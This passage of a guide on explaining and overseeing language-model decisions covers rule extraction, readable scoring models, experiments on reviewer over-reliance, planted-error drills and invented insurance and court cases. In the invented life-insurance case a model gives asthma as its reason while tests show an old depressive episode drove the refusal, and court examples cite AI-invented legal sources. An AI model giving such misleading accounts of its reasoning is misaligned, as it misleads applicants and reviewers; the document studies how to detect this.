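A mistake in the facts is harder to find. Suppose the laboratory wrote the date as 03/07/2028, meaning 3 July, and the model extracted 7 March. The program then applies the right rule but rejects a valid claim, and its record is identical to the one in the table. Someone could find the error only by checking the laboratory report or asking the patient, who knows when she had the test.

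### How accurate the rules and facts are

Kant and colleagues first tested seven models on a simplified hospital policy with nine test claims. When asked directly whether each claim was covered, five of the models got seven claims right every time. They failed on the claim of a police officer whose son had bitten his ankle. The policy excludes injuries arising from police service, but not every injury to a police officer. They also failed on the claim of someone who had punched himself in the face to impress friends, which is not an accident.

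When the models translated the policy into Prolog without help, six of the seven scored between 41% and 73%, below their own direct answers. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and", so a firefighter's injury was excluded only if the firefighter was also over 80. Results improved when experts first specified which facts a claim would contain. Three of four models then scored 100% on the simple policy, and the best model, o1, scored 95% and 87% on two longer sections of the student plan. In these later tests, the claims were already in Prolog, so the scores measure how well the models wrote rules, not how well they read a file.

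Jurayj and colleagues tested how well language models read 100 tax cases. They gave the models rules that experts had already written in Prolog, and similar solved cases as examples.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 extracts the facts, expert rules decide | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| The same, accepted only if two runs agree | 84 | 6 | 10 |
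| GPT-4.1 extracts and also calculates directly, accepted only if both agree | 47 | 0 | 53 |

The rules were correct, so the remaining errors in the second row came from how the model translated the facts. Passing doubtful cases to a person removed some of these errors, and in the last row all of them, but it meant a person had to handle more than half the cases. The dataset's creators had also edited the statutes to remove ambiguity, which an insurer cannot do to a policy it has already sold.

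Current models write much better rules. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had them turn US tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of code and correct it against sample returns. The program GPT-6 wrote got 100% of new returns entirely right, while GPT-6 got at most 66% right when it calculated them directly, even with web search. Programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with the same method got 85% and 72.5% right.

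A perfect score on the 51 test returns does not prove every rule correct, because those returns exercised only about 73% of the program's branches. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 of Opus 5.5's rules and tried to prove mathematically that each always agreed with a reference version. They succeeded for 43. Of the other seven, six had errors by Opus 5.5, and one had an error in the reference, which gave widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. An insurer could use the same check when it rewrites its rules.

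Tax forms are an easy case because they are written for ordinary taxpayers and leave little to interpret. Parts of a health policy, such as waiting periods, age limits, annual maximums and lists of covered treatments, are similar. The second design therefore suits the health insurer's claims tool. A court could use it for deadlines and interest but not for most of a judgment.

### Simple scoring models and Rudin's argument

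Written rules work when a policy already states the conditions. Underwriters have to estimate risk, so an insurer may prefer a statistical model learned from past data. The insurer can still choose a model that people can read, as Rudin (2018) recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

Rudin argues that an explanation added to an opaque model can never match it completely, because one that did would itself be a readable model and nobody would need the opaque one. The explanation is therefore wrong for some people, and nobody knows which ones. In her main example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts used. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision needs a black box.

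One readable type of model adds up a separate contribution for each fact:

score = base + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(smoking) + …

Each f is a curve or a short table that an underwriter can print and inspect. Rich Caruana and colleagues showed the value of this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, but a doctor who relied on the pattern would have sent them home. People could see the asthma term in the readable model and remove it. An earlier team had found a neural network more accurate on the same problem but decided not to use it, because nobody could tell what else it had learned.

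Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models often lose negligible accuracy when the data are a table with meaningful columns. This is convincing for an application form but less so for forty pages of hospital letters, where a specialist's remark may matter and fit no column. A life insurer also has trouble measuring the loss, since it may take decades to learn whether an applicant was a good risk. In practice it would compare the results of the readable model and the less explainable one with the judgments of experienced underwriters. If the readable model matches those judgments nearly as often as the other, the insurer has little reason to accept a model it cannot explain. If it doesn't, the insurer can have the language model flag passages that fit no column and leave those to an underwriter.

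In this design, the language model writes the letter from the finished calculation. With the invented points table, for example, it can truthfully write that the insurer would have accepted the applicant as a non-smoker. It might still add that her weight counted against her, although weight is not in the table. Software can catch this by comparing every reason and number in the letter with the calculation. If there are only a dozen possible reasons, fixed sentences written by a person are safer and cost almost nothing.

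This design suits the life insurer best, because its application form already asks for most of the facts. If a language model fills in the rest from the medical file, the insurer has the same extraction problem as in the second design.

### Words that resist rules

Many legal terms have no fixed boundary. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" and gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether it covers bicycles. "Reasonable", "medically necessary" and "accidental" raise the same problem. Adding more rules never quite removes it, because cases will always arise that the drafters had not imagined.

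A designer can easily hide an unexplained decision in a single field. If the rule is "pay if the treatment was medically necessary" and the language model fills in "yes" or "no", the program's record looks complete, but the model has made the whole decision without giving reasons. To test a field, two experienced employees can each fill it in for the same fifty old files. If they often disagree, the field contains a judgment rather than a fact.

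*PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking contracts against a company's policy, reduces the problem by having the model answer many small questions, such as whether the contract sets a deadline, before fixed logic decides. An insurer could likewise replace "medically necessary" with questions about the diagnosis, earlier treatments and the specialist's recommendation. This works for routine claims, but the rule should send the rest to a person, who can give their own reasons. Rules and scores cannot replace most of the reasoning in the court's drafts, because judges decide what is reasonable in almost every contested case.

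### Checking the extracted facts

Rules can also give a false sense of security if nobody checks their inputs. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a prototype for commercial insurance with ten underwriting rules, some of which send an application to a person regardless of the system's confidence. The paper acknowledges that these rules use facts extracted from the application, such as a driver's number of violations, rather than the official driving record. If the model misses a violation that should trigger a rule, the rule doesn't apply. Where an official source exists, the program should read it directly.

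For facts that appear only in letters and reports, the tool can require an exact quotation with each one, and software can confirm that the quotation is in the document. This catches invented facts but not misread ones, since "03/07/2028" is in the laboratory report even if the tool misreads the date. The form also needs separate entries for "no" and "not found", so that an applicant isn't recorded as a non-smoker because the page about smoking is missing.

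If a model gets each of 30 facts in a file right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 74% of files will be entirely correct (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). The insurer should therefore measure the error rate for each fact separately, using files that people have read in full, and concentrate on the few facts that can change a result.

The applicant can do some of the checking herself. If the insurer sends her the extracted facts before it decides, she will notice at once if they include asthma she never had or a wrong test date. She is less likely to notice an omission, especially from a letter she has never seen, and she may not report an omission that helps her. But the list costs the insurer little to send, and she can correct it without knowing anything about language models.

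## Checking that human review works

If a language model misreads a laboratory date or recommends refusing an applicant whom the insurer should accept, a human reviewer has to notice. Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act both rely on that reviewer, but neither law specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch. Researchers in other fields have measured how many errors reviewers do catch, and an insurer can measure this among its own staff.

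### Automation bias and its opposite

According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to attend to. Experts are susceptible too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

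Reviewers can also depart from good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had one that ignored sex and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans. Participants followed the two AIs equally often, and the discriminatory one shifted their choices against women and Italians. But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant also influenced their choices. Overruling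 the AI often therefore does not necessarily mean that a reviewer is careful. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The evidence on judges is less alarming. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. It finds the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions less impressive than some had hoped and less damaging than some had feared. This is only partly reassuring about the court's drafting tool, because a judge can disregard a number more easily than several pages of well-written reasoning.

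### Explanations that persuade

Several earlier experiments suggest that an underwriter would not catch more errors if the tool explained itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes a similar result in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with a simple, easily understood explanation made the clinicians' choices significantly worse.

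The question matters more for language models because they explain nearly everything they write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

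| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised it further, while sources alone lowered it by ten points, even though participants opened a link in only about 28% of cases. People also agreed less when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's explanations put Brazil's share of the continent's population at over two-thirds, but included figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make it about half.

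Sources can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

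The 23 losses followed a pattern. When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, the result should worry an insurer whose tool links every recommendation to a page of the medical file. In the asthma example, too, the hospital admission and the guideline were real.

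### Explanations that help people check

Review worked better in an experiment that resembled court work. In Los Angeles, a company that has bought a consumer's debt can win a lawsuit by default if the consumer never responds, but court staff must first check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly assigned 66 law students to make these checks with or without a language-model assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passages.

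The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They improved most on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages. For example, they made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided. The trial provides less evidence about the most serious errors, because only 11 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have defeated the claim. Students caught the defect in 8 of those reviews without the assistant and in 9 with it.

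The assistant's design probably helped. The model first picked out quotations, and it wrote its recommendation only after software had confirmed that they were in the file. A student could check a payment date against the quoted line in seconds. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had found the same principle in a simpler task, solving mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze.

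Many legal questions can't be settled by pointing to a line in the file. For these, a tool can set out the arguments for several answers instead of defending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 members of the public, who classified social-media posts under German criminal law. One version of the tool recommended a single provision and gave a reason. Another gave arguments for and against several provisions without preselecting one. When the researchers planted an error in the tool's output, 46% of people using the first version still chose the right provision, compared with 74% using the second. When the advice was correct, people took longer with the second version (a median of 236 seconds, against 204). The second version also did not improve the reasons people wrote. A court could configure its drafting tool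 similarly, so that the judge reads the best case for each party before any proposed result.

Doctors, students and members of the public are imperfect stand-ins for an insurer's staff, and no published experiment seems to have had underwriters or claims handlers review a language model's recommendations. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a design in which underwriters can override any recommendation, but this helps only if they notice the error. An insurer therefore has to run its own tests.

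### Time per file

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists measures such as how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect, and it recommends a maximum workload. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment for EU institutions, so a good result does not prove compliance with either law. An insurer can still use the same measures.

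Suppose a claims handler at the health insurer reviews 200 files in an eight-hour day (all figures here are invented). Without breaks, the handler has 2.4 minutes per file. If a file has twelve pages, that is 12 seconds a page to read the file and make a decision.

Very different habits can produce the same average. The handler might approve 150 simple invoices in 30 seconds each and spend about eight minutes on each of the other 50, which could be sensible. The insurer should therefore look at the times for individual files, especially those that ended in a rejection.

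Review times can show that nobody read a file, if they are very short, but they can't show that somebody did, because the log records only that the file was open. Worledge and colleagues report that staff in the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case, and that a case averages 55 pages. In one sample, the court granted all 92 default requests, although six had defects that should have defeated the claim.

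### Departures from the recommendation

Over a five-day week, the handler reviews 1,000 files and departs from the recommendation in 30, or 3%. This may mean that the advice is good or that the handler isn't scrutinising it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it in 95% of cases, which is equally ambiguous by itself. How often reviewers depart from a recommendation can also reflect their employer's wishes. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override a system that sorted job seekers into categories, but the EDPS reports that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

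To interpret the 3%, the insurer has to find out how often the handler agreed with a wrong recommendation:

1. Draw a random sample of 200 from the 970 files in which the handler agreed.
2. Have experienced colleagues decide them afresh, without seeing the recommendation or the handler's decision.
3. Have them decide the 30 departures in the same way.

Suppose they find 12 wrong decisions in the sample, or 6%, which suggests about 58 among all 970. Of the 30 departures, 25 corrected a mistake and five introduced one. The tool was therefore wrong about 83 times, and the handler caught 25 of those errors, or 30%. Because the sample is small, the true share caught could plausibly be from 20% to 43%.

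This estimate is only as reliable as the colleagues' decisions. If two of them often disagree about whether a treatment was medically necessary, the insurer cannot reliably count errors on that question. The check also happens after the patients have received their letters, so the insurer must reopen any claims it finds were wrongly rejected.

### Planted errors

A more direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the insurer knows to be wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes making such exercises standard practice. The insurer could take 40 closed claims whose correct outcome is clear, put an error into the tool's output for each, and mix them into the handler's ordinary work. It must make sure no letter goes out on a test file.

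The handler catches 26 of the 40 planted errors, or 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/40) ≈ 0.075, which gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.075 ≈ 0.15 and a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 80%. So the insurer cannot tell whether the handler misses half of such errors or only a fifth. Halving the margin would take 160 planted errors, which is easier to manage across a whole team.

The breakdown by type may be more useful than the total:

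| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or amount among the extracted facts | 16 | 14 |
| Exclusion that does not apply to this patient | 12 | 8 |
| Important letter missing from the summary | 12 | 4 |

These numbers are small, but the gap between the first and last rows is unlikely to be due to chance. This handler checks what is on the screen against the file but seldom looks for what is missing. The errors should also include plausible ones, because in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, a provision close to the right one misled people far more than an irrelevant one.

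The insurer must also count false alarms, since a handler who rejected every recommendation would catch all 40 errors. It can do this by adding test files with correct recommendations. If the handler also decides some test files without a recommendation, the insurer can find out whether the tool improves or worsens their decisions.

In this example, the handler caught 65% of the planted errors but only about 30% of the real ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and people who expect a test pay more attention. Airport security uses this effect by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling the screener at once whether they missed one. The test is therefore good training, but its result probably overstates how well the reviewer does in ordinary work. A law firm can run the same exercise with citations. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach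 and Henderson (2026) compiled 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors, originally to test AI systems that check citations.

An underwriter could catch every planted error and still miss a hidden influence, such as the depressive episode in the asthma example. Finding such influences still requires running the tool on edited files.

### Improving a weak review

If reviewers miss too much, the insurer can change the order of work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the machine's output, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. This is too slow for 200 files a day, but an insurer could require it for expensive claims and for every proposed rejection.

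A second reviewer also helps, but less than if the two made mistakes independently. If each independently missed 35% of errors, both would miss only about 12% (0.35² ≈ 0.12). Two handlers who read the same summary will tend to miss the same letter if the summary leaves it out. The second reviewer should therefore start from the original documents, without knowing what the first decided.

The EDPS says organisations should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. It also wants them to reassess their oversight whenever they update the system. A new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one, but some may be of a different kind, so an insurer that replaces its model should plant new errors based on the mistakes it finds when testing the replacement.

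## Worked examples: a refused life-insurance application and a drafted judgment

The two cases in this section are invented, including their dates, guidelines and figures. Both are set in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Both tools are new, so the exemption for older systems doesn't cover them.

### An application refused in four minutes

A 35-year-old woman applies for life insurance because her bank wants it for a mortgage. Her forty-page medical file records asthma, with a hospital admission in May 2027, and a single depressive episode in 2013, when she was a student. On 14 March 2028 a language model reads the file and recommends refusal because of the asthma. An underwriter opens the model's summary and one hospital letter, and approves the recommendation after four minutes. The insurer sends her a refusal without reasons.

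On 20 March the applicant writes back, citing Article 15 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act. She asks whether the decision involved software, which of her data counted against her, and what would have changed the result.

The insurer's staff first work out which duties apply:

- Article 22(1) GDPR: probably applies, because nobody can assess forty pages in four minutes, and staff approved 98 of the last 100 recommended refusals.
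- Article 22(4) GDPR: the insurer needed her explicit consent, because the decision rests on health data.
- Article 22(3) GDPR: she can put her view to a person and contest the refusal.
- Article 15(1)(h) GDPR: the insurer must explain the logic involved by 20 April.
- Article 26(11) AI Act: the insurer had to tell her about the tool without being asked.
- Article 26(6) AI Act: the insurer must keep the logs for at least six months.
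- Article 86 AI Act: the insurer must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, so far as the GDPR does not already require it.

The insurer would gain little by disputing the first point on the ground that SCHUFA concerned a score that another company relied on, whereas this underwriter works for the insurer. If she never assessed the file, no human made the decision, regardless of who employs her.

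### Three replies

In their first draft, the staff describe the technology:

> We assess applications with an advanced language model that uses billions of parameters to analyse medical documents. An experienced underwriter reviews every case. Your overall risk profile did not meet our criteria. Details of the model are confidential.

In the second draft, they copy the model's stated reasons:

> We refused your application because of your asthma. Your file shows that you were in hospital for asthma in May 2027. Under our guidelines, an admission in the past 12 months is a serious risk. You are welcome to apply again after May 2028.

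Before writing the third draft, they check the facts against the original documents and run the model 50 times on each of four versions of the file.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 |
| Different street address for the clinic | 48 |
| Every mention of asthma removed | 47 |
| Every mention of the depressive episode removed | 3 |

They then write:

> A computer program read the forty pages from your doctor and recommended that we refuse your application. An underwriter approved this after four minutes, citing your asthma. We are treating the refusal as an automated decision. The program also gave your asthma as its reason, so we tested this by running it 50 times on each version of your file. It recommended refusal in 48 runs on the unchanged file, in 47 when we removed your asthma, and in only 3 when we removed your depressive episode in 2013. The recommendation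 therefore depended mainly on that episode, which we should have disregarded under our guidelines because it was a single episode that ended more than five years ago. Because you were recently admitted to hospital for asthma, the guidelines allow us to accept you, charge you more or refuse you. We have withdrawn the refusal, and another underwriter will assess your application by 28 April without seeing the recommendation. Until then you have no cover from us, which may delay your mortgage. We enclose the recommendation and the documents the program read. Please tell us if anything in them is wrong or missing.

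The first five rows below are the GDPR test, and the last two come from Article 86.

| Requirement | Describes the technology | Copies the stated reasons | Reports the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | Fails; "medical documents" could mean anything | Fails; leaves out the episode | Passes |
| Procedure and principles | Fails; fits every applicant | Fails; the guideline cited did not produce the result | Probably passes; explains this result, but not how the model treats such episodes in general |
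| Truth | Misleading about the underwriter's review | Fails | Passes, if the insurer has the evidence |
| Intelligibility | Fails; the words are simple, but she learns no reason | Passes | Passes |
| Usefulness for contesting | Fails | Fails; she would dispute the wrong thing | Passes |
| Role of the system | Fails; does not reveal that the model recommended refusal | Fails; does not mention the model | Passes |
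| Main elements of the decision | Fails | Gives the underwriter's reason only | Passes |

The copied reply does the most harm because it reads so well. The applicant would probably wait until May, apply again and be refused again, since the model recommended refusal in 47 of 50 runs even without her asthma. With the technology reply, she would at least know that she had no answer. A manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or taking legal action (Sozialministerium, 2025). She could not sensibly do either on the basis of the first two replies.

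Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to know the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing, which the five-part test leaves out. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice noted that the Working Party's guidelines call for "real, tangible examples" of these. Only one of the three drafts gives such an example, in its remark about the mortgage.

The third letter gives the applicant evidence for a claim against the insurer, and the insurer's lawyers will object to it for that reason. But by then the only alternatives are a letter that explains nothing and a false one. If the insurer had run the same 200 tests on 14 March, they would have cost about 14 cents each, or $28 in total, and it would not have sent the refusal.

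The second letter could have been nearly right if the test results had been different. Suppose removing the asthma had cut the refusals from 48 to 2, and removing the episode had left them at 47. The insurer would then have needed to add only the model's role and the test result to the copied reasons. The applicant would have received almost the same text in both situations.

If the underwriter had spent an hour on the file and formed her own view, the insurer would write the letter under Article 86 instead, and would give her reason for the decision separately from what caused the tool's recommendation.

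### The evidence behind the third reply

Each statement in the third letter needs something in the insurer's records to support it.

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program read forty pages and recommended refusal | A log with the documents, the extracted text, the instructions, the retrieved guidelines, the model version and the complete output |
| The program gave asthma as its reason | The same output, with the fullest working the vendor supplies |
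| An underwriter approved it after four minutes, citing asthma | The times, the documents she opened and the reason she entered when she approved it |
| She had a depressive episode in 2013 | The doctor's original note, which a member of staff has read |
| 48, 47 and 3 refusals in 50 runs | Every edited copy and every output, from the same model version and settings, with the result for the changed address |
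| The guidelines disregard such an episode | The edition in force on 14 March 2028 |
| The new underwriter will not see the recommendation | A setting that hides it, and a log showing that nobody opened it |

The information in the fifth row is the easiest to lose. If the vendor had replaced the model on 18 March, the insurer would have to write that it cannot establish why the old model recommended refusal. That statement would be honest but would fail the test, and the insurer would also need to have an underwriter decide the application afresh.

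A language model may help to word the letter, provided that a member of staff compares each sentence with the records.

### A judgment that began as a draft

In the second case, a homeowner sues a roofer, who works alone, for 18,000 euros over a leaking roof. The court's tool analyses the submissions, selects six precedents and drafts the reasoning. The judge reads the case file and all six precedents, replaces one, rewrites the section on damages, and signs the judgment against the roofer.

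The tool is high-risk because it selects precedents based on the facts of the case and applies them. Both parties are natural persons, so the court must tell them that it uses the tool. The roofer can also ask under Article 86 what part the tool played, unless national law restricts that right. He probably cannot obtain the judge's intermediate drafts of the judgment.

He probably cannot use the GDPR to demand information about the logic involved, because this judge did decide the case. Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, goes further. Under its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), drafts that an AI system generates for a judge never count as automated decisions. A national council cannot settle that question, because Article 22 is EU law and its application depends on what the judge did. The clause is correct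 only when the judge personally, completely and critically reviews the draft, as the instruction also requires.

The ordinary data protection authority cannot help the roofer if he wants to complain about the court's use of his data, because Article 55(3) of the GDPR excludes courts acting in their judicial capacity from its supervision. In Spain, the judicial council's own data protection directorate supervises them instead. A bill that the Spanish government approved in March 2025 would also make that directorate the market surveillance authority for courts' high-risk systems. Supervision by the council protects judges from government interference. But the council also audits the tools, and its documentation centre supports some of the projects to draft judgments, so a litigant might reasonably want a supervisor with less of a stake in the tools.

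### Whether the judgment's reasons are enough

For most purposes they are. The roofer's lawyer can read the six precedents, check the reasoning against them and appeal if it is wrong, whoever wrote the first version.

Courts outside the EU have also looked mainly at whether the reasons are sound. In Johannesburg, three judges dismissed an appeal in a dispute between parents over their children's schooling, although the judgment under appeal contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations. They found that the acting judge had reached the right result, according to Broughton (2026) in *South Africa*. One of the three wrote separately that the errors were consistent with AI hallucinations and referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council for investigation.

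The Superior Court of Québec annulled an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026). The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the court agreed with the claimants that AI had made up every legal source behind the award. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's own judgment, so the arbitrator may not delegate the reasoning to a tool without sufficient review. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the court added that an award may stand if AI played only a minor part.

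The two outcomes are compatible because the South African judges could confirm the result on other grounds, while the award had no real legal basis left. In both cases, though, the problem was discovered because the sources were invented. If the roofer's judge had signed a draft with six real precedents without reading them, the text would look sound and nobody would have a reason to investigate. A reader therefore cannot tell from the judgment's reasons whether the judge reviewed the tool's work.

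### How European courts disclose the use of AI

In a judgment of 7 June 2024, a Dutch judge at the Gelderland court openly used ChatGPT to help calculate compensation for solar panels that a neighbour's new storey had put in the shade. IamExpat's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict* reports that the judge estimated "partly on the basis of ChatGPT" that such panels last 25 to 30 years, and used 27.5. The judge also took the price of electricity from ChatGPT. According to CMS (2025), a court spokesperson said that judges might have used it before without mentioning it.

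Critics mocked the judge for relying on a chatbot, but because the judge disclosed it, the losing side knew which figures to check. It would have been better to let the parties respond to the figures before the judgment, since a party who first reads them in the judgment can dispute them only on appeal.

Readers learned by accident that the higher administrative court of Hesse had used ChatGPT. On 24 June 2026 the court referred a question to the Court of Justice about Ukrainians who had first fled to Georgia, and five of the web addresses it cited ended in a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT. VISAGUARD's *Administrative Court of Hesse reveals use of AI in writing judgments*, a post by a visa service, points out that the court cited a 2025 article for a Georgian decree of February 2026. The court replied that its findings were correct and had other support, that the use of AI falls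 within judicial independence, and that the necessary cross-check had taken place. The mismatched article suggests that the cross-check covered the facts but not every source.

Spain has detailed rules but no express duty to inform the parties. Under the January 2026 instruction, judges may use only the AI systems that the justice administrations or the council give them. The software may generate a draft only when the judge wants one, and the judge must be able to change all of it. Judges may use other tools only for study and only with publicly available material, and they may never enter case data.

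The council enforces the last rule. It fined a judge 1,000 euros for disclosing case information through an unauthorised channel after the judge drafted a judgment with ChatGPT and forgot to delete the queries from the text (Zol FM). Using AI was not itself the offence, according to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026). The fine protects the parties' confidentiality, but it does not establish that they had a right to know about the tool. The Swiss tool Chat-TF, which CEPEJ lists, reduces the confidentiality problem by replacing names before it sends a query to an outside chatbot and restoring them in the answer.

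The regional court in Darmstadt, Germany, refused to pay a medical expert because he had produced large parts of his report with AI without disclosing it, according to heise online's *Court cancels fee*. A court appoints an expert for that person's own knowledge, much as parties choose an arbitrator. It would be odd for courts to expect experts to disclose their use of AI but not disclose their own.

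Judges can fairly reply that they do not tell the parties when a clerk wrote the first draft, and that nobody thinks the judgment is worse for it. But a judge can ask a clerk why a precedent is missing and get a meaningful answer. Article 86 also applies to AI systems and not to clerks. And one tool may make the same mistake in hundreds of judgments, so people in other cases have an interest in knowing where a court used it.

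For the roofer's case, a sentence such as "The court used AI to support its work" would not be enough, because it would be equally true if the tool had only corrected the spelling. The court could write:

The court used a drafting tool, which worked from the parties' submissions to select six precedents and draft the reasoning on liability and damages. The judge read the case file and all six judgments, replaced one of the precedents and rewrote the section on damages.

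To support this, the court has to keep the tool's original draft and a record that the judge opened the six judgments.

Alternatively, the judge could write the draft first, and the tool could then compare it with the case file and list factual points that the draft seems to omit. The European Commission regards such a check as improving completed human work, so it can fall outside the high-risk category if the tool does not suggest how to answer those points. The judge would save less time, but the reasoning would be the judge's own from the start.

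### A rejected health claim and a research question

The health insurer's claims tool falls outside point 5(c) of Annex III, so a patient whose claim it helps to reject has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. If a handler approves the rejection in 30 seconds, Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply in full, including its limit on the use of health data. The patient could then demand the same kind of letter as the life-insurance applicant.

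A public sickness fund would have duties under both laws. In the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool is high-risk even if it only helps a case handler decide which applications for healthcare an outside body should examine in depth.

The law firm's research assistant usually makes no decisions about people. Suppose it gives a lawyer the wrong limitation period, and she advises a client not to sue. The client has lost money through bad advice, and his remedy is against the lawyer. An explanation of how the model arrived at the period would not help him, but the lawyer could have prevented the loss by checking the statute.

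### Checklist

1. Name the decision, the person it affects, the controller, the provider and the deployer.
2. Establish from records of real cases whether a person makes the decision. If not, find a ground in Article 22(2) GDPR and, for health data, meet Article 22(4).
3. Compare the tool's intended purpose with Annex III, write down the classification and check which dates apply.
4. Agree with the vendor on access to its instructions, fixed model versions, notice before it retires a model, and help with requests.
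5. Give the model tasks whose output a person can check, and leave written rules to ordinary software.
6. Log everything the model received and produced, and what the reviewer did. Set a deletion date.
7. Before first use, complete the required impact assessments and try to explain twenty old decisions truthfully. If this fails, choose another tool.
8. Tell people that the tool is in use and how to ask for an explanation.
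9. Plant errors and recheck a sample of approved cases to find out how many mistakes reviewers catch.
10. Before each refusal, check the decisive facts against the original documents.
11. Run the same model on edited copies of the file, including facts it did not mention, and keep every result.
12. If the tests contradict the stated reasons or the guidelines, have a person decide the case afresh.
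13. Write the letter with the data used, the tool's role, the rule, the tested change, the consequences and the way to contest the decision.
14. Match every sentence of the letter to a record, and delete any sentence that has none.
15. When the vendor changes the model, repeat steps 7 and 9.
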